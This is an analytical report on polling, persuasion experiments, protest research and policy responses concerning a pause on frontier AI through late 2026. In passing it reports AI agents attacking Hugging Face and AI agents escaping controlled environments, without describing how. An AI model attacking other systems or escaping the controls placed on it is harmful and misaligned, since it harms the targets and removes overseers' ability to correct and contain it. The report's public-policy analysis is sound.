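*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults on a proposal to require tests of AI programs before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against. Sixty percent found it convincing that the tests would hurt innovation and that companies would pass the costs on to consumers, but 84 percent found it convincing that caution was better even if it slowed some innovation. After reading them all, 79 percent favored the proposal and 20 percent opposed it.

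The pollsters asked respondents for their opinion only after presenting the arguments, so nobody knows how many people the drawbacks put off. Required testing is also a much smaller step than a pause.

Other pollsters mentioned the trade-off only briefly. Gallup asked Americans in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Eighty percent said it should, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, cites a September 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89 percent of 1,928 adults put safety ahead of speed even if this slowed development.

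These numbers are less impressive than they look. "Even if development slows" describes a drawback only to people who want fast development, and most Americans think AI is already moving too fast. Many of them probably see a slowdown as a benefit.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that studies and polls on AI risk, makes it possible to compare questions with and without a price. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 1,007 likely voters answered online on June 10 and 11, 2026. Three questions warned them that critics expected a policy to slow innovation or AI development:

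- 59 percent supported government testing of advanced models for national-security risks.
- 65 percent supported a formal safety review before release.
- 71 percent supported a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release.

Two other questions didn't mention slower innovation, and support was no higher. Sixty-five percent preferred required review to voluntary review, and 62 percent preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. Across eight questions, support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of wording, although the institute presents them as eight framings of federal oversight. The range does suggest that mentioning slower innovation does little to reduce support for a safety rule.

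Mentioning China may reduce support more. When the institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, the question included the objection that adversaries like China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Support was 55 percent, with 26 percent opposed, the weakest result for any proposal in the survey that people could support or oppose. The question also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, which may have reduced support just as much.

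CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar tension in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. Respondents wanted AI development to slow down, though very few wanted it to stop completely, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes can be met only if China slows down too, which is roughly what the treaty campaigns want. Opponents of any pause could also cite this survey.

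*UK Compass* comes closest to testing specific trade-offs. In December 2025, YouGov asked British adults (2,774 after weighting) to choose between two defensible statements on each of six issues. On oversight, 78 percent wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10 percent preferred to trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. On copyright, 70 percent wanted AI companies to get creators' permission and pay them, while 17 percent thought the companies needed access to keep Britain competitive. Majorities also chose the more protective statement on dependence on American AI (69 to 15 percent) and children's use of AI tools (67 to 23 percent).

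The other two issues were much closer. A national digital ID would make services easier to use, and people opposed it by 51 percent to 35. Sharing anonymized health data with companies could help develop treatments, and people opposed it by 48 percent to 41.

The British public picked safety every time, as the report's summary says, but the majority shrank when the other side offered something people could imagine using. These two issues are about privacy, so they are an imperfect guide to a pause. Still, a question about delayed medicine would probably divide people more than one about slower innovation. In the United States, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 57 percent expected AI to benefit medical research, while only 19 percent expected it to benefit the economy. To test support for a pause against a serious drawback, a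 pollster could ask people whether they would wait three more years for a cancer drug.

### Slowing down and banning

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) measured support for slowing AI down separately from support for banning it. In mid-2023, 1,099 US adults rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Support averaged 4.79 for slowing development and 4.71 for bans, including bans on smarter-than-human AI and on the data centers that could train it. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support either.

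The gap between support for a slowdown and support for a ban is a little larger than it looks. Agreement counted as support on every ban statement, but the slowdown score included a reverse-scored statement opposing regulation that slows AI. People gave an average of 4.90 to "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". If they had been perfectly consistent, the opposite statement would have averaged 3.10, but it averaged 3.40, apparently because some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Without the reversed statement, support for a slowdown averages 4.89, still only slightly higher than support for a ban.

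But nobody in that survey had to choose. The AI Policy Institute made people choose, and the answers depended heavily on the alternative:

| The two options | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety rules, or no regulation | 78% rules, 8% no regulation |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety rules | 21% ban, 66% rules |
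| No new local data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | 57% none, 21% no rules |
| No new local data centers, or data centers with AI rules | 38% none, 47% with rules |

The ban would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proved it safe. This is close to what PauseAI wants. The ban was worded almost identically both times and neither question mentioned a drawback, yet support fell from 63 percent to 21 percent when the alternative was safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that the 63 percent were rejecting unregulated AI more than they were calling for a ban, which seems largely right.

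However, the survey described the safety-rules option generously, saying that models would have guardrails to address extreme risks, including AI that evades human control. PauseAI's main argument is that nobody knows how to build such guardrails for the most advanced systems. The question gave respondents no reason to doubt that the guardrails would work, and a voter who assumes they will has no need for a ban. The same survey found that 82 percent thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is in effect a conditional ban. So within two days, the same pollster found 82, 63 and 21 percent support for roughly similar restrictions.

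The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, tested the prohibition from the institute's own Superintelligence Statement almost word for word. In the survey, 69 percent agreed with the prohibition, 9 percent disagreed and 24 percent were unsure. More people, 83 percent, agreed with the principle that humanity must remain in control of AI, and fewer, 14 percent, were unsure.

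In October 2025, University of Wisconsin researchers asked 2,519 adults whether they agreed that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits". About 26 percent agreed, half disagreed, and 24 percent neither agreed nor disagreed (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Their definition of AI included self-driving cars and face recognition in photo apps, so someone could disagree with the statement and still want to ban superintelligence. But the result gives a rough idea of how many Americans would object to AI however large the benefits were.

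### Data centers close to home

Opinion on data centers has moved much faster. In February and March 2026, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found 49 percent of respondents opposed to new data centers in their area, 21 percent in favor and 30 percent neutral. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61 percent and support had fallen to 14 percent, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opposition among Republicans rose from 39 to 54 percent. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and their answers shifted by about as much as the overall results, so a different mix of people can't explain the change.

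Reluctance to live near something large and industrial explains only some of the opposition to data centers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities.

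The AI Policy Institute's results also suggest that people partly object to AI itself. Support for refusing local data centers dropped by 19 points when the alternative included rules for the AI systems inside, such as safety requirements and retraining for workers. Those rules wouldn't reduce a data center's noise or water use. Neither the institute nor Annenberg mentioned tax revenue or construction jobs, which a county board has to consider, so these polls leave out much of what a county could lose by refusing a data center.

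### How firmly people hold these views

Many poll answers are fairly unstable. Annenberg asked the same people about local data centers twice, four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.55 between their answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept their position relative to everyone else. Some respondents presumably changed their minds for good reasons, and others may have given whatever answer came to mind that day.

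Making respondents choose between two statements, as *UK Compass* does, avoids the tendency to agree with any statement, but it gives whoever writes the statements a lot of influence over the result. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one statement was about keeping humans in charge and protecting children, families and privacy. The other was about letting AI progress "move fast", with narrow liability for companies. The first won by 80 percent to 10, which is unsurprising given the wording. The AI Policy Institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but its questions about a ban included no objection to the ban.

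The institute also recruited its sample from panels of people who volunteer for online surveys. It found that concern rose from 41 percent among voters under 35 to 73 percent among those 65 and older, but AP-NORC, Ipsos and the Wisconsin researchers all found younger people more worried than older ones. They asked different questions, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the institute's results for smaller groups of voters.

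Polls are weakest on whether any of this would change a vote, because respondents can call every goal important without choosing between them. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. We can't tell from these answers whether they would give up a lower rent or a better health plan for either goal. Lakshya Jain, political data director of The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. In the magazine's polling, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Randomized message tests are better than polls for finding out what changes people's minds, and the November 2026 elections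 will be a better guide to what changes their votes.

The parties haven't given voters much to choose between yet. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, and the share answering "about the same" was highest for AI regulation, at 24 percent. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, thinks there are real rewards for whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach. But people who see little difference between the parties on AI may vote on other issues.

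## What experiments show about messages and protest tactics

Suppose a poll found that people who had read articles about AI wiping out humanity were more likely to want a pause. The articles might have persuaded them, or they might have read the articles because they were already worried. Unlike a poll, an experiment can separate these explanations, because researchers choose at random who reads the articles. Large random groups will be similar on average in age, politics and prior worry, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is almost certainly the reason.

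The experiments on AI messages suggest that a few minutes of reading noticeably changes people's beliefs about AI but changes their opinions about policy rather less. It is much less clear whether people then act. None of these experiments tested a message about the downsides of a pause, so we still don't know how voters would react to Casar's promise that they could keep ChatGPT.

### How much a warning changes beliefs

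In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested extinction warnings on 10,800 people in three experiments, mostly in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across groups.

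The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are modest, but participants had read only a few lines of text.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether such warnings distract people from present harms, as Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had argued against the 2023 pause letter. They found no consistent sign of distraction. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support. But that result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

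*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as humanlike, treats this as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. That distinction seems right, because money a foundation spends on one problem is no longer available for another, even if people can worry about both.

Longer texts can change attitudes more. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some also read a mock news article of around 400 words. One version described better medical diagnoses, safer streets and personalized education, and the other presented the same areas as under threat. On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it further by 0.67, but raised support for federal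 regulation by only 0.21. The positive article raised expectations by 0.40 and did not reduce support for regulation.

The negative article also increased agreement by 0.31 points with the statement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring support for a pause. The results are less certain because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skim, so the people who remained in the article groups may have been more careful readers from the start.

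Opinions about policy also changed less than beliefs when the message was about the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI's environmental effects, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. Participants rated AI's likely effect on the environment from -100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. A text about AI's enormous energy use lowered the rating by 29 points, and a text about energy savings raised it by 21. The negative text increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points, from an average of 42. Whether the text was attributed to a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

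Campaigns against data centers often start with concerns about electricity. Based on these results, telling people how much power AI uses will probably change what they think of AI more than which laws they support. However, Brodeur and colleagues asked about regulating AI companies in general. A proposal for a nearby data center that would raise electricity bills might produce a larger change.

### Whether concern leads to action

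In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

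This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise concern, because the two teams measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between messages, so one message had to rank last even if all of them were persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that read nothing, so their scores can't show whether any of the messages made people more willing to act. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior, which people often do badly.

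The two studies are fairly consistent. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms, and present harms remained their main concern even after reading about extinction. So a warning can make extinction seem more plausible and still be less persuasive than a message about jobs.

I would not treat the ranking of themes as settled, though, because three messages per theme is very few.

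One message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health theme's overall score. People picked the other two mental-health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. A different set of extinction messages might also have scored differently.

Average responses can also obscure a message's effect on the people a movement most needs. Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for advocacy organizations, say that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety, themselves included, to act. They think, probably rightly, that such people are unusual. But if one reader in a thousand gives up a career to campaign after reading about extinction, PauseAI might gain more from that message than from one that most people mildly prefer.

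*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring action. Its survey, conducted in October and November 2024, covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

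In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of three petitions, one matching each statement. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5, but the pessimistic statement had no significant effect.

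The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad to describe the effect of the pessimistic statement, the one most like a campaigner's speech. Still, the result is discouraging for campaigners who expect to mobilize people by talking about jobs. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which may explain the result.

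About 43 percent of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3 percent signed on Change.org. Inconvenience may explain some of the gap, because the link came at the end of the survey and led to another site. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any of the statements changed how many people signed.

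The effects on policy opinions didn't last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no differences between the groups. The smaller sample made small differences harder to detect, and Donald Trump's election win and the fall of the German government in the meantime may also have affected opinions. The participants also read only one statement once, whereas a real campaign can repeat its message for years. Still, a petition drive that depends on a single burst of publicity should probably collect its signatures quickly.

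A message that mobilizes people may mobilize them for something other than restricting AI development. Someone who is afraid of losing a job might be satisfied with retraining or a tax on robots, neither of which would stop a company from training a larger model. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use everyday harms to win broader rules, such as safety tests before release, that would also help protect against catastrophes. They admit that the effort could produce only narrow rules, such as age restrictions for chatbots.

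### Telling people about Hugging Face

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which parts they like. The first script included warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

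Between the rounds, more details came out about the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack, and reports that this account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

If this is right, extinction messages may have done badly in October 2025 partly because people had no real example to think of. But focus groups are much weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Participants hear one another, so one horrified person can influence the rest. Engagious had no control group and gives no sample sizes or scores. It also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. A better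 test would randomly assign people to hear the same script with or without the Hugging Face story.

In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophes. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", but not a pause. Campaigners may therefore not need to persuade people of the risk of extinction to win support for moderate rules, but they would probably have more trouble justifying a halt without doing so.

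Engagious also tested an opposing script, whereas most message experiments give each participant only one side. Participants didn't believe many of the script's claims of great improvements in health, food production and the economy. This might mean that people don't think they would lose much by slowing AI down, or that the script was bad. Engagious presents its work as showing a compelling case for safety rules, and a consultant working for an AI company might write a stronger case against them. Some conservative men objected that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

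### Disruptive protest and its effect on moderates

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how people react to protests they see as harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the Spanish-language site Psyciencia, and covered movements on the left and the right, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. They tended to see such protests as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified less with the movement.

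Activists may not expect extreme tactics to reduce support. In an earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, self-identified activists were willing to use such tactics because they thought these would win popular support. The researchers acknowledged in PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) that some protesters have other aims and may want to put pressure on an institution or simply express their anger.

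Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments made everyone read about a protest, whereas in reality far more people hear about disruptive protests than peaceful ones. For example, if a peaceful march wins over two in every hundred people who hear about it, and a blockade wins over one in a hundred but reaches ten times as many people, the blockade wins five times as many supporters. This is a good objection if the blockade wins people over on balance, but if it puts off more people than it attracts, the extra coverage makes things worse.

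A blockade might also help a moderate group in the same movement. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's most extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. It could be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if people blame the whole movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on this effect with 2,772 participants. Everyone read about one invented group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied whether the first group's agenda was moderate or radical and whether its tactics were peaceful or radical.

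In the first experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics lowered average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 but raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25, a gain about a quarter the size of the radicals' loss. In the second experiment, on climate change, support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and people became slightly more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. Both gains were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

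Simpson and colleagues conclude that a flank's radical tactics help the moderates and its radical agenda doesn't. The averages from the animal-rights experiment are a little less tidy:

| Average support for the moderate group | First group used peaceful tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| First group had a moderate agenda | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| First group had a radical agenda | 5.12 | 5.17 |

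Radical tactics helped the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' demands were moderate, but by only 0.05 points when their demands were extreme. The difference between these effects fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a group that blocks roads while demanding a permanent ban would do little to help a group that marches for a pause.

Simpson and colleagues point out that the design probably favored a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. In real politics, an opponent would try to convince people that the two groups were the same.

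Ostarek and colleagues, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organization. But exposure to the protest was not randomized, so a growing interest in climate news might explain both changes.

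None of these studies of tactics involved AI, so their results may not apply to AI protests. Many British people already knew Friends of the Earth and could distinguish it from Just Stop Oil, but presumably far fewer people can distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI. Someone who sees news footage of activists blocking the entrance to an AI company may never learn that a more moderate group exists, and may decide that people who want to stop AI are extremists. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see a report of either a blockade or a peaceful march, then asking what they think of PauseAI.

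## What has followed the campaigns against frontier AI since 2023

By early December 2026, no government had ordered a pause in training frontier models, and no treaty limited it. Companies had come closer than governments to doing what campaigners wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some work for a few weeks, but they cited safety and security and did not credit the protests.

The public record (laws, votes, spending reports, company statements and news coverage) is good evidence of what happened, and usually of when. It is much weaker evidence of why, because the security incidents of 2026 alarmed protesters, lawmakers and executives at the same time.

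| Demand | Government response | Company response |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on models beyond GPT-4 (2023 letter) | Summits and safety institutes, but no pause | Kept training, and published safety policies |
| Every major lab pauses if the others do (Stop the AI Race) | No action | Leaders endorsed a slower pace, but no joint pause followed |
| Treaty limiting large training runs (PauseAI) | A US-China dialogue that sets no limits on training | Not applicable |
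| Prohibition of superintelligence (2025 statement) | A bill in Congress | OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |
| Freeze until the public has more say (Irreplaceable) | No action | No action |

The table leaves out attention because all of these demands received it. It also leaves out whether the responses reduced harm, because nobody knows whether any of them made a catastrophe less likely.

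### After the 2023 letter

In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This sounded like partial compliance with the letter, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, and OpenAI kept extending GPT-4. Anthropic and Google both released new models before the end of the year. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

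The letter's other requests are easier to match with later events. It asked laboratories to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and policymakers to set up capable regulators. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration about the risk of catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute to test advanced models.

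It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT was already one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, so governments would have had to respond to it anyway. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which could have given ministers reason enough to hold a summit. The letter probably helped make the subject respectable, but it was one influence among several.

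The companies' safety policies came closest to the letter's main demand, because some included a promise to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

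A company can withdraw a promise like this whenever it wants, and Anthropic dropped its pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Stop the AI Race built its demand around the same worry about stopping alone, but Anthropic responded to that worry by loosening its own commitment.

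### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would also have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

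Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not limit which models a company can train.

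New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois' SB 315 is a similar disclosure and audit law. None of the three laws requires anyone to stop training AI models.

The sponsors of the Californian bills mostly asked for something milder than a pause. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and Encode, a youth-led policy group, co-sponsored both bills. Louder demands for a halt may have made these groups look moderate, as the experiments on radical flanks suggest, but finding out would require interviews with legislators. In the clearest causal chain in the record, which does not include protest, a vetoed bill led to an expert report and then to a weaker law.

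Opponents of state AI laws have tried to remove them altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Whether Congress should override the states was still a central dispute in the 2026 elections, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which drew on the technology site TechCrunch.

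Meanwhile, the federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump created a process through which developers could choose to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, and gave as their reason AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

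### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar published on September 23, 2026 comes closer than any of these laws to what PauseAI wants. Its main provisions, as set out in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, are:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
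- a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal body is running and has set safety rules
- a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities
- up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the rules, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies

The corporate death penalty would force a company to dissolve permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

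The pause has a condition for ending but no deadline. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by being slow to staff the department. More likely, a president who disliked the pause would staff the department quickly and tell it to write weak rules. The sponsors would be giving a great deal of power to whoever ran the department, and for now Trump would choose that person.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may also cover more than the name suggests. The press release describes AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. But a summary of the bill quoted by MeriTalk includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching human performance is a much lower threshold than exceeding it, so a permanent ban might cover models that companies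 already have, depending on which tasks a regulator counted.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

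Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would start the domestic pause first and direct the government to seek agreements afterwards, with export controls as one way to slow other countries down. AI development would therefore be most likely to move abroad between the start of the pause and an international agreement, and the bill can't fix the length of that period.

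The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it had not become law by late November. Around then Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote that Congress had to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, and that "it can't wait until 2027". Congress probably won't do either before then. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January.

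### The White House accord and the talks with China

On September 29, six days after the sponsors published their bill, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might catch careless practices, but these terms do not limit how fast a company can train its models.

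Still, Trump had dismissed the warnings as a hoax that month, so even a weak accord was a change for him. It may have been a concession to public concern, a way to head off stronger rules, or both.

A few days earlier, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump's November trip to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed four aims the two sides shared, none of which involves slowing AI development: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

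In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent disclosed this in a television interview afterwards and that no written statement from the talks included it. The agreement is a spoken promise about weapons and falls far short of a verified limit on training. The talks still matter for a future treaty, since governments that cannot warn each other about accidents are unlikely to let each other inspect data centers. But Trump said at the same summit that he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology, so he was not presenting the talks as a first step toward a treaty.

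Campaigners had been asking for cooperation between the United States and China for years, as had many others, including Representative Ro Khanna, who wanted an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. A trade summit was already scheduled, and that may be enough to explain the timing.

### What the election changed

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed some of their victories to voters' anger about data centers. The AI industry had spent heavily on the election, though not all on the same side.

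Leading the Future, whose funders include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which described both groups as unabashed promoters of AI. Neither group campaigned for a pause, so voters could hardly approve or reject one by choosing between their candidates.

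The side of the industry that favors lighter regulation had a larger share of its candidates elected. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won without its help. In close races, most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

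*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates favored by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These results are less informative about AI than they look, because the largest crypto group alone accounted for $166 million of the groups' total spending.

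The industry's losses also don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because party probably explains more of these results than AI does. Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, including in South Carolina. UA.News reported that several Republicans backed by Public First lost too, although they had the support of people who wanted stricter rules.

The spending most clearly connected to AI policy came earlier, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His loss might have discouraged other politicians from regulating AI, but the reaction turned against Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October AI groups were changing their tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. In Florida, Leading the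 Future spent over $2 million helping to elect Byron Donalds governor, but he came out in favor of state regulation anyway.

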